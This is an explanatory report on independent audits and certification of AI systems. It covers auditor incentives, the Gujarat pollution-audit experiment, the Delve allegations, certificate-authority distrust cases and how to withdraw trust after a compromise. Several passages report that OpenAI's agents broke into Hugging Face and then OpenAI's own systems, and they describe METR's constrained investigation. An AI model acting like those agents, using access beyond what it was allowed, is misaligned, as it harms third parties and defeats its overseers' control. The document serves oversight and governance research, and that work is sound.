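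The auditor needs to see the training data and the model's internal states, which many providers would refuse to show. The auditor and the provider also need the same type of GPU and the same software, and the provider has to use slower calculations that give identical results each time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these calculations and the record-keeping increased training time by 13% to 50%.

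A perfect replay shows only that the provider followed the agreed recipe in the steps the auditor checked. If the agreed data contains examples that teach the model to help with cyberattacks, the model will be dangerous even when every step matches.

### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose an auditor misses a dangerous fault by mistake 5% of the time. If a second auditor misses it equally often and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

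Now suppose both auditors use the same scoring program, and it hides the fault 3% of the time. Neither auditor can find the fault in those cases, and both still miss it in 0.25% of the rest. The chance that both miss it is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0025, or about 3.2%, which is almost 13 times as high as 0.25%.

The table shows the effect of adding more auditors or giving each one its own program. Each program has a 3% failure rate, and the programs fail independently.

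| Number of auditors | All miss the fault, shared program | All miss the fault, separate programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.05% |

If the auditors share a scoring program, paying for a third auditor reduces the risk only from 3.2% to 3.0%. Giving two auditors separate programs reduces it to 0.6%, and writing a second program will usually cost much less than a third audit. The programs must differ in substance, because two programs that use the same AI model to judge the answers may make the same mistakes.

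The auditors may also share a question set, a data centre or a former employer. If the provider gives both auditors accounts it can recognise, it can alter the answers they both receive. Auditors who earn most of their income from the same provider may both hesitate to fail it, even if they have never spoken to each other.

A re-run can't avoid all of these shared causes, because it has to use the same questions and settings to be comparable. Debian has a similar problem, since anyone who repeats a build starts from the same source code. But different people can at least do the rebuilding, and Levsen asks others to set up their own rebuilding servers so that users don't have to trust him alone. An AI scheme can ask for re-scoring with a separate program and a small test by another method, rather than a second full run of the first auditor's test. The certificate should list what the two auditors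 had in common.

### Cost and access

Repeating an audit at the lowest assurance level would add $300,000 to $600,000, at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. A scheme can spend much less by repeating only some audits. If it re-scores a sample of transcripts from every audit and fully repeats one audit in ten, the full repeats add about 10% to the total cost. An auditor that falsified five audits would then have a 41% chance of having at least one repeated. The scheme has to choose the audits at random and keep the choice secret until the first auditor has submitted its results, as with the back-checks of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in the next section.

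Providers can reasonably object that a second auditor gives thieves another way in, which roughly doubles the risk of a leak if both auditors are equally secure. A second audit can also delay a release.

That objection is strongest when the second auditor wants the weights or training data, and much weaker when it wants only transcripts. Transcripts can still contain working attacks, so the second auditor should read them on the first auditor's premises or at a neutral site. It can usually re-run the audit through ordinary queries to the model. If it needs the weights, using the neutral data centre described earlier avoids making a second copy, but a fault or an intruder there would affect both audits.

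Investigating a serious incident requires deeper access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR then called for independent researchers to lead such investigations or review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

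The provider and the scheme should agree on this access before the first audit. If they wait until the two auditors disagree, the provider will have a strong reason to refuse access to whichever auditor reported the worse result.

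## Choosing, paying and overseeing the auditor

A provider that can refuse access to an auditor that criticizes it can usually also refuse to rehire that auditor. Suppose the hospital's auditor charges the provider $400,000 a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. The auditor could lose $2 million in fees if it fails the assistant, but it loses nothing by wrongly passing it unless someone finds out.

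Cryptography doesn't change that calculation. If the auditor knowingly records eight harmful answers as three, hashes, signatures and logs will protect the false record as well as they would a true one. A second auditor could expose the lie by re-scoring the transcripts, but it may want the same provider's business. A scheme also needs rules for who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who checks their work.

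### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. The most common such audit in the US is SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data and writes a report the company can show to buyers. In March 2026, an anonymous writer who worked for a company that had been a Delve customer accused the start-up of inventing evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms then signed without checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

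The accusation rests largely on draft reports that Delve left publicly accessible through an online spreadsheet, which its chief executive said was a mistake. DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about device-scanning software in 493 of them. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and conclusion before the customer had described its system. Of the 494 reports, 259 covered a period of months, and all of those said the auditor couldn't check whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left.

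If each company had only a 2% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance that none of the 259 companies lost one would be about 0.5%.

Delve denied the accusations, and its chief executive assured customers that their reports were valid. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company said that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. It also said that customers choose their own auditors.

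Templates could explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words. They are less able to explain test results that appear before the auditor knows what the system is. But the leaked files were drafts, and an honest auditor could have replaced the results before signing. DeepDelver says the audit firms did not replace them. An investigator would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working notes to settle the question.

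Business partners reacted quickly. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) reported that Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, took down an article praising the company, and that Delve switched off the button for booking demonstrations. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reported that Delve also left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. These decisions protect reputations and don't establish fraud. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, called the allegations specific enough to take seriously but said he had not verified them. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that Delve disputed the claims and the situation was still unfolding. A ruling by a court or professional body, based on the auditors' files, would be much stronger evidence than any of this.

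DeepDelver's account of being a Delve customer is useful even if the wider accusation turns out to be wrong. The customer adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long, and it stayed silent when Delve's software gave buyers false answers. Many buyers never opened the report. A few asked to see the penetration test (a simulated attack), which the customer had never carried out, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. The customer wanted a quick pass as much as the sellers did, and only the buyers who asked for evidence caused it any difficulty.

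### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar problem with pollution audits. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different rules would make the auditors more honest.

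Under the existing rules, plants chose and paid their own auditors. The rules otherwise looked strict: auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

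The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, which made four changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
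3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

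Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent dust readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

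"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the auditors' dust readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

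Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. If the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, the difference shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

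The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that results could weaken after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

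### What carries over to AI

The most useful result for an AI scheme is the behaviour of the firms that worked under both systems. Auditors had already faced certification, limits on repeat audits and the threat of expulsion, and had still reported what their clients wanted. An AI scheme with the same rules could fail the same way if providers hire and pay the auditors and nobody repeats their work.

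Back-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. A college could take another sample from the same pipe ten days later, but an AI provider may have changed its model by then. Re-scoring stored transcripts is the closest equivalent, because both auditors judge the same answers. A scheme could reasonably pay a bonus for accurate scoring, but it should not pay one for matching a second auditor's overall result, because that would discourage auditors from trying unusual attacks that the second auditor might not think of.

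Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that failed its audit. Honest AI audits would change providers' behaviour less if failing had no consequences, and a provider in a voluntary scheme could leave after failing. Even in Gujarat, where plants risked losing their water and electricity, around 30% submitted no audit in a given year.

### Who chooses and who pays

The companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors. Each alternative removes some of the pressure on the auditor but creates other problems.

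| Who chooses | Who pays | What improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Provider, after the verdict | Nothing | The provider can withhold the fee or hire someone else next year |
| Provider | Provider, in full before testing | The provider can't withhold the fee | It can still hire someone else next year |
| Scheme, by lot | All providers, through a common fund | The auditor's income doesn't depend on the verdict | Bribes; an auditor with the wrong skills |
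| Insurer | Insurer | The payer loses money if a false pass leads to a claim | Neglect of harms that the policy doesn't cover |
| Government | Taxpayers | No provider controls the auditor's income | Political pressure; pay too low to attract experts |

Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

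A lottery also prevents weak providers from seeking out a lax auditor. In the earlier example of a lax auditor with a tenth of the market, a lottery would cut the share of certified systems that are unsafe from 10.5% to 1.7%. The lottery should draw only from auditors with the right skills. It should also allow a provider to reject an auditor for a stated conflict of interest, such as work for a competitor, but unlimited rejections would let the provider choose its auditor again.

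A common fund would be affordable for the largest companies. If six companies each needed one $450,000 audit a year, and the fund also paid to repeat one audit in full, the total would be $3.15 million, or $525,000 per company. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company at the Illinois law's threshold of $500 million. Smaller providers would need cheaper audits or contributions based on their revenue.

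The fee also has to cover the work. In Gujarat, the low price was a sign that auditors were cutting corners. DeepDelver says Delve's opening price of $15,000 fell to $6,000 during negotiations, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI certificate should be suspicious of a $20,000 audit that is presented as equivalent to a $300,000 one. A scheme can help by publishing what each audit cost and how many hours it took.

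### Rotation, consulting and accreditation

Rotation requires an auditor to give up a client after a set number of years, so that familiarity doesn't make the auditor loyal to the client. Rotation does little by itself if the provider chooses the replacement, since the next auditor will also want to please the provider. Gujarat's three-year limit hadn't prevented false reports. When the US tightened its rules for financial auditors in 2002, three former heads of the securities regulator supported compulsory rotation, but the final law did not include it.

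Frequent rotation would also waste effort, because each new AI auditor has to learn how the provider's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work. A fixed three-year appointment that the provider can't end early or renew would give the auditor time to learn, and the auditor wouldn't have to compete for another term.

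Consulting gives the auditor a second source of income that the provider can threaten. If the hospital's auditor earns $400,000 from the audit and $2 million from helping the same provider design its filters, the provider could punish a bad verdict by cancelling the consulting, without touching the audit contract. The auditor would also be judging filters it helped design. A ban on such consulting should cover the auditor's parent company and subsidiaries. It should also apply for a year or two before and after the audit, or the two sides could delay the reward until the audit is over.

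Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit, and that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Disclosure takes little effort, and a scheme could require it immediately. But if an auditor discloses a $2 million consulting contract, the hospital still has no way of knowing whether it influenced the verdict.

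Accreditation requires an outside body to check an auditor's competence before the auditor can work. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with extra endorsements for specialities, so that a firm qualified to test for cyber misuse couldn't automatically certify protection against biological weapons. An accreditor can test applicants by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they find. This test doesn't show whether a firm will report the faults it finds when a major client objects, so the accreditor also has to inspect finished audits.

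### Liability and an overseer

If the hospital could sue the auditor over a false pass, the auditor would have more to lose. In the opening example, the auditor risks $2 million in fees by telling the truth. If exposure would cost it $10 million, lying is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 20%. If the chance is 10%, exposure has to cost more than $20 million to deter lying, which a firm of twenty people probably couldn't pay.

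Central payment makes a much smaller penalty effective. An auditor that loses no fees by failing a client has no reason to risk even a 10% chance of exposure. A bribe from the provider would have to exceed the auditor's expected loss of $1 million, and both sides would have to commit a crime to arrange it. When the provider pays the fees, the auditor feels pressure even if nobody says anything.

Making auditors liable for every wrong result would drive away honest ones, since the hospital's test passes a dangerous assistant about 18% of the time by chance. A fairer rule would make auditors liable for false statements and for departing from the audit protocol without saying so. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith auditors, provided they follow established best practice. The law should also require auditors to carry insurance, so that the hospital can collect damages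 if it wins a lawsuit.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to find violations, modelled on the non-profit body that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since 2002. That body decides who may perform audits, conducts investigations and sets fines. The AI version would also be a non-profit and could withdraw accreditation, while the government would have final approval of its standards. It would need enough freedom to keep up with the industry.

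To do more than register auditors, the overseer would need the right to open any audit file without warning, choose which audits a second team repeats, and run the lottery that assigns auditors. It would also be an attractive target for lobbying. A levy fixed for several years would stop providers from cutting its budget after a critical decision, and publishing its inspection results would let outsiders judge whether it was doing its job. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors' work, although companies that fund these assessments would have an interest in the results.

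### The shortage of auditors

The main objection to these measures is that few organisations can test a leading AI model well. Many of their experts come from AI companies, and long waiting periods would exclude some of the best. A ban on consulting might cost small firms the income that keeps them in business. If only three auditors qualify and two have conflicts of interest, a lottery would have only one to choose from.

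The shortage strengthens the case for changing who pays auditors. If three auditors share six large clients equally, losing one client costs an auditor half its income. An auditor with a hundred clients would risk a much smaller share of its income by offending one.

Better terms may also attract more auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it had room for, even though the colleges would be checking their work. This suggests that strict checking need not deter auditors if the pay is decent. It does not suggest that new experts in AI auditing will appear quickly, because Gujarat's market had 42 audit firms in the first year, and it is easier to train someone to measure waste water than to test an AI model.

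In the meantime, a scheme can make better use of the existing experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia, so that no single firm needs every skill. The hospital's auditor could hire a university team for the hardest attacks and do the rest itself. Re-scoring transcripts takes less skill than designing a test, so a wider group could do the back-checks. A scheme could start with disclosure, the consulting ban and central payment, then add the lottery once each speciality has four or five qualified firms.

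### METR's terms at OpenAI

An auditor that takes no fee is still not fully independent if the company controls its access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits. The credits were for experiments and were not income, but the investigation would have been difficult without them.

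OpenAI limited the investigators to events from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. OpenAI first allowed the team two days on site. After the team raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. The team received more than a thousand full transcripts, too many to read in that time, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

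OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. OpenAI's comments also led METR to change some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

METR defends the arrangement, saying that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that harsh treatment could discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. It admits that these concerns influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. It also praises OpenAI for sharing more data when asked, and thinks the investigation sets a strong precedent.

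Critics reply that a company with this much control shouldn't get credit for an independent investigation. They argue that the scope left out the most important questions, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They also object that the investigators couldn't question the internal model most involved in the attack, and that they analysed the transcripts mainly with a model that had taken part in it. OpenAI said it had closed the internal model to its own researchers too. Some critics praise the investigators and blame OpenAI's terms. Their main concern is that METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back.

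METR largely concedes that last point in its own defence. Its report is far more informative than a company's account alone, and it describes large-scale misconduct by OpenAI's agents that the company had strong reasons to play down. METR also states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report discloses. Other auditors should do the same, but such a statement covers only what the investigators saw, and a narrow scope can keep damaging evidence from reaching them.

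A scheme could keep most of what OpenAI legitimately wanted to protect and still give the investigators more freedom. The contract could list what the company may remove from the report, such as personal data and details that would help an attacker, and let a third party who has read the full version settle disputes. The investigators could choose the dates and questions. If every provider had to accept these terms before any incident, investigators would not have to worry about losing the next invitation over a critical report.

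## Withdrawing trust after a compromise

An investigation may also find an intruder in the auditor's own systems. Suppose this happens to the hospital's auditor, which has certified 40 AI systems. Someone has to decide which certificates are still valid, and the auditor can't do this alone, because the intruder may have altered the firm's records and the firm has a financial reason to play down the damage.

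### The response, step by step

The body that runs the scheme has to be able to complete all seven steps of the response even if the auditor refuses to help or has gone out of business.

| Step | Who does it without the auditor | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the compromise | An outside investigator | A contract that lets the investigator enter the auditor's offices and copy its machines |
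| Find its earliest possible date | The investigator | Log roots and access records stored outside the firm |
| List the certificates affected | The scheme | A public log of all certificates |
| Warn relying parties | The scheme | Contact details for customers, insurers and regulators |
| Suspend or revoke | The scheme | A public status list, signed with the scheme's own key |
| Audit again | Other auditors | Spare staff, and a copy of each tested system |
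| Publish an account | The investigator | A right to publish that neither the auditor nor its clients can veto |

The steps should overlap. The scheme should stop the auditor from issuing certificates as soon as it has credible evidence of a compromise, such as a signature in the public log that none of the signers made. It should also send a first warning within a day or two that says what the investigator knows so far and what is still uncertain.

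The scheme should suspend doubtful certificates first, because it can lift a suspension but a revocation is permanent. It should then revoke those that turn out to be false or whose systems fail a new audit. If it revoked certificates on suspicion alone, a competitor could ruin an honest auditor with a false accusation.

To find the earliest date the compromise could have begun, the investigator should look for the last day the auditor was demonstrably sound. The first known false certificate is too late a starting point, since DigiNotar's intruder was inside its systems for more than three weeks before he produced one. The starting point depends on the cause. If a scoring program was faulty, it is the day the auditor installed the program, and other auditors who used it may have the same problem. If a tester was bribed, it could be the day the tester joined the firm, but only the audits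 that person worked on are in doubt. Neglect may have no clear starting date, in which case every certificate is in doubt.

### Repeating 12 audits or 40

Suppose the investigator concludes that the intruder can't have entered before March 1, and the auditor has issued 12 of its 40 certificates since then. If a trustworthy dated log shows which 12, only those need a new audit. Without such a log, all 40 need a new audit, because the intruder could have altered older records or backdated a false certificate.

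Each new audit takes six weeks, and the other auditors can do four at a time:

- With the log: 12 / 4 × 6 = 18 weeks
- Without it: 40 / 4 × 6 = 60 weeks

The average wait for a new result is 12 weeks with the log and 33 weeks without it. At $300,000 per audit, the bottom of the price range for the lowest assurance level, the total cost is $3.6 million with the log and $12 million without it. A firm of twenty people probably couldn't pay either amount, so the scheme needs insurance or a common fund.

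The log has this value only if outsiders hold its roots from before March 1. A vague date also adds work. If the auditor issued two certificates a month, each extra month of uncertainty would mean two more audits, or about three weeks.

The other auditors should start with the systems that could do the most harm. An assistant that can run code on a hospital's network should come before a chatbot that answers questions about parking.

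### WoSign and its auditor, 2016

Browser makers have withdrawn trust from several large certificate authorities and publicly explained why. In 2016, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, acted against WoSign, a Chinese authority. Authorities had to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an older, weaker hash function, by January 1 of that year. WoSign evaded the deadline by backdating new certificates. It had also bought another authority, StartCom, without telling Mozilla. Representatives of the two companies denied both accusations until the evidence was conclusive, according to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016).

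Firefox stopped accepting WoSign and StartCom certificates dated after October 21, 2016, and blocked the backdated ones that Mozilla had found. Older certificates continued to work because both companies had many customers, and Mozilla said it wanted to "reduce the impact on web users" (quoted in The Register, 2016). Google also withdrew its trust, which Whalley (2016) announced in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*. Mozilla (2017) later scheduled the complete removal of both companies for January 2018.

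The cut-off relied on dates written by a company that had just falsified dates, so Mozilla threatened to remove both companies immediately and permanently if it discovered any more backdating.

Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* describes certificates that contained an unchecked advertisement and validity periods that did not match WoSign's documentation. Google had noted that a competent auditor should have caught many of these problems. Mozilla's announcement did not include a plan to re-examine the office's earlier audits of other companies. An AI scheme that bars an auditor should also re-examine that auditor's earlier audits of other clients, since the same carelessness may have affected them.

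WoSign could apply again from June 1, 2017, once it had completed a list of required actions. According to Mozilla, StartCom could apply sooner if it proved that WoSign did not control its staff or code.

### Symantec, 2017–2018

Symantec was much harder to remove. In January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid web certificates, under brands that included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. On January 19, 2017, a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017).

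The known problem grew as Google asked more questions. Symantec first reported 127 faulty certificates, but the number rose to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Google's proposal of March 2017 gives these figures, and Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, reproduces it along with the final plan of July 27. Chrome then removed Symantec in stages:

| Date | What changed |
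|---|---|
| December 1, 2017 | Last date for certificates from Symantec's old systems; DigiCert takes over |
| April 2018 | Chrome rejects Symantec certificates issued before June 1, 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome starts to reject all remaining certificates from the old systems |

Symantec's oldest certificates lost trust first because outsiders had much less information to check them with than they had for newer ones. Symantec was not required to log all its certificates publicly until June 2016.

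Google's timetable included several concessions to websites. Google first proposed rejecting the oldest certificates in August 2017 but moved the date to April 2018, partly because many companies avoid changing their systems at the end of the year. Until December 2017, websites could still get temporary replacement certificates from Symantec's old systems. Google also exempted a few authorities that operated under Symantec but were independently managed and audited. The last step reached a small share of Chrome users first and everyone over several weeks, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*.

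Some participants in Mozilla's forum thought this was too generous. Alex Gaynor argued that four months was enough time to replace a certificate, and that an authority shouldn't benefit from dragging out the process. Another participant pointed out that browsers had cut off DigiNotar abruptly without disaster, and someone replied that DigiNotar had served mainly one country. Others wanted Firefox and Chrome to use the same date, because two deadlines would confuse website owners. One of them disclosed that he worked for a company that sold Symantec certificates.

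Even with the long timetable, well over 1% of the million most popular websites, or more than 10,000 sites, still used a certificate that Firefox was about to reject in the autumn of 2018, although DigiCert was offering free replacements. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* said the owners were apparently either unaware of the change or waiting for the deadline. Mozilla postponed the last step to a later version of Firefox. The process took 21 months from the first public post to Chrome's final step.

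### Entrust, 2024

Entrust lost the browsers' trust through repeated failures rather than one large discovery. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) says that the company misinterpreted the industry's requirements, and that its attempt to fix the problem led to further errors unrelated to security.

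Ben Wilson, who manages Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, asked Entrust to make its case in a public report by June 7 and set out what the report should cover (Wilson, 2024). On July 31, Wilson (2024) explained in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that the report's commitments weren't meaningfully different from those Entrust had made in 2020 and then broken. To regain trust, he wrote, a company needs to give a candid account of its failures, a credible plan and commitments that outsiders can measure.

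Chrome and Firefox continued to accept Entrust's existing certificates. Chrome rejected only those issued after November 11, 2024, and Firefox only those issued after November 30. No website would have to replace its certificate early, and because a web certificate could last at most 398 days, the last accepted one would expire by early January 2026. Companies that used Entrust on their internal networks could configure Chrome to keep accepting its certificates.

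Chrome avoided the weakness in the WoSign cut-off by using public log timestamps to decide when a certificate was issued. Firefox still used the date the authority wrote in the certificate. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, argues that Firefox's rule provides almost no security, because an authority can backdate a certificate, keep it out of the logs and probably never get caught. Like Chrome, an AI scheme should use the date a certificate entered the log.

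Entrust kept some of its business through an agreement with another certificate authority, SSL.com. Entrust checks applicants, while SSL.com confirms who controls each website, issues the certificates and takes responsibility for any mistakes. When experts are scarce, AI audit schemes could similarly let testers at a compromised auditor keep working under another firm, which would check their results and sign the certificates.

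### Immediate or staged withdrawal

Google's March 2017 proposal gives three reasons for withdrawing trust from Symantec gradually. Websites that suddenly lose a certificate have no time to compare other certificate authorities. Visitors see so many error messages that they learn to ignore them. If only one browser acts, people blame that browser.

Similar problems would arise with AI certificates. If a scheme suspended all 40 certificates in one day, many hospitals would probably keep using systems they depend on, and might ignore the next suspension too. But a staged withdrawal leaves some people using unsafe systems in the meantime. Staging also favours large certifiers, because the more customers a certifier has, the harder it is to remove. One forum participant accused Symantec of acting as if it were too big to fail.

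The best choice depends largely on whether anyone can tell the sound certificates from the false ones. Browsers had lost confidence in Symantec and Entrust, but most websites with their certificates were genuine. DigiNotar's false certificates were already in use against people in Iran, and nobody had a complete list of them, so immediate removal was justified.

The hospital can roughly calculate when to switch off its own assistant. Suppose going without it until the new audit would cost $100,000, and using an unsafe assistant over the same period would cost $2 million on average. The hospital should then switch the assistant off if there is more than a 5% chance that it is unsafe.

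In the earlier example, 0.6% of honestly certified systems were unsafe, compared with 10% of all systems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the intruder altered the hospital's certificate. If an altered certificate carries no information about safety, the chance that the assistant is unsafe is 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.5%, and the hospital can keep using it. But intruders have more reason to alter results for unsafe systems. If half of all altered certificates belong to unsafe systems, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.5%, and the hospital should switch the assistant off.

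The hospital may also have a less disruptive option, such as letting the assistant write code but not run it. The scheme could sensibly suspend the 12 certificates issued since March 1 at once and leave the other 28 in force while a second auditor re-scores a sample of their transcripts. If the scheme had no trustworthy log, it would have to suspend all 40 or accept a risk it couldn't measure.

A scheme can take steps in advance to make withdrawing trust easier. Google originally proposed limiting new Symantec certificates to nine months, so that everyone could move to another authority within that time if Google had to take further action. An AI scheme could also limit each auditor's market share and pay other auditors to keep some staff available.

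### When nobody checks for revocation

Revoking a certificate adds an entry to a list but doesn't change the certificate itself. If the provider leaves a revoked certificate on its website, the signature still verifies, because verification uses only the certificate and the auditor's public key. A hospital that never checks the list will keep relying on the certificate.

The Entrust case shows how easily this can happen even when software does the checking. Many programs besides Firefox use Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, but they usually get it in a simpler format with no standard place for a cut-off date. Ayer surveyed prominent programs and suppliers of such lists shortly before the deadline, and found that the vast majority would handle the cut-off date wrongly. Most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject even the old ones that should have kept working.

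An AI certification scheme can reduce the problem by issuing certificates that expire quickly. Suppose 200 hospitals use a certified assistant and only 20 check the list of revoked certificates. If the scheme revokes the assistant's certificate, the other 180 will keep relying on it until it expires. That takes six months on average for a one-year certificate revoked at a random time, but only about two weeks for a one-month certificate that the scheme has to renew each month.

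The renewal would be a short signed statement that the scheme knows of no reason to withdraw the certificate, and it wouldn't require a new audit. The scheme should sign it with its own key, because an intruder with the auditor's key could otherwise keep renewing false certificates. Hospitals would still have to notice the expiry date, but they could read it on the certificate.

The scheme should also publish a list of valid certificates, not only revoked ones. A list of revoked certificates can't include a forgery that nobody has discovered, but anyone checking the valid list would see that the forged certificate is missing. Insurers could make a monthly check of the valid list a condition of cover.

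### What current AI laws provide

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, national authorities approve the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Article 36 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the authority to investigate without delay if it has good reason to think a body is failing in its duties. The authority must hear the body's side and can then restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval. If it does, it must make sure the body's files are kept and report within three months on how the change affects existing certificates.

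If the authority withdraws approval, the body's properly issued certificates remain valid for nine months on two conditions. A national authority must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another approved body must take responsibility for the systems immediately and finish its own assessment within 12 months. National authorities can extend the nine months by three months at a time. In the example without a log, other auditors could finish only 32 of the 40 audits within 12 months, so eight systems would miss the deadline.

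If a country fails to act against an approved body, the European Commission can withdraw the approval itself under Article 37 of the EU AI Act (2024). Article 45 of the Act requires approved bodies to tell one another about certificates they have suspended or withdrawn.

However, two steps still depend on the body that has lost its approval. It must inform its clients within 10 days, and the authority orders it to withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. A bankrupt or uncooperative body might do neither. Article 36 also doesn't require anyone to warn customers such as the hospital, or explain how to identify the bad certificates.

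From January 1, 2029, California's AB 1405 allows only auditors on its registry to sell the audits it covers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no rule for reports the auditor has already issued, so a hospital might not know whether to keep relying on one.

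Its companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to establish procedures for selecting and regulating independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, would have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's status and required certifiers to withdraw certificates from systems that didn't meet their requirements. The summary of the final law mentions neither provision, although the agency's procedures could still cover withdrawal.

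The White House accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, so its members have no agreed way to disqualify one. Until that changes, the hospital can protect itself with a contract that requires the provider to report any doubt about its auditor within two days, pay for a new audit by another firm, and let the hospital switch off the assistant without a penalty while it waits.
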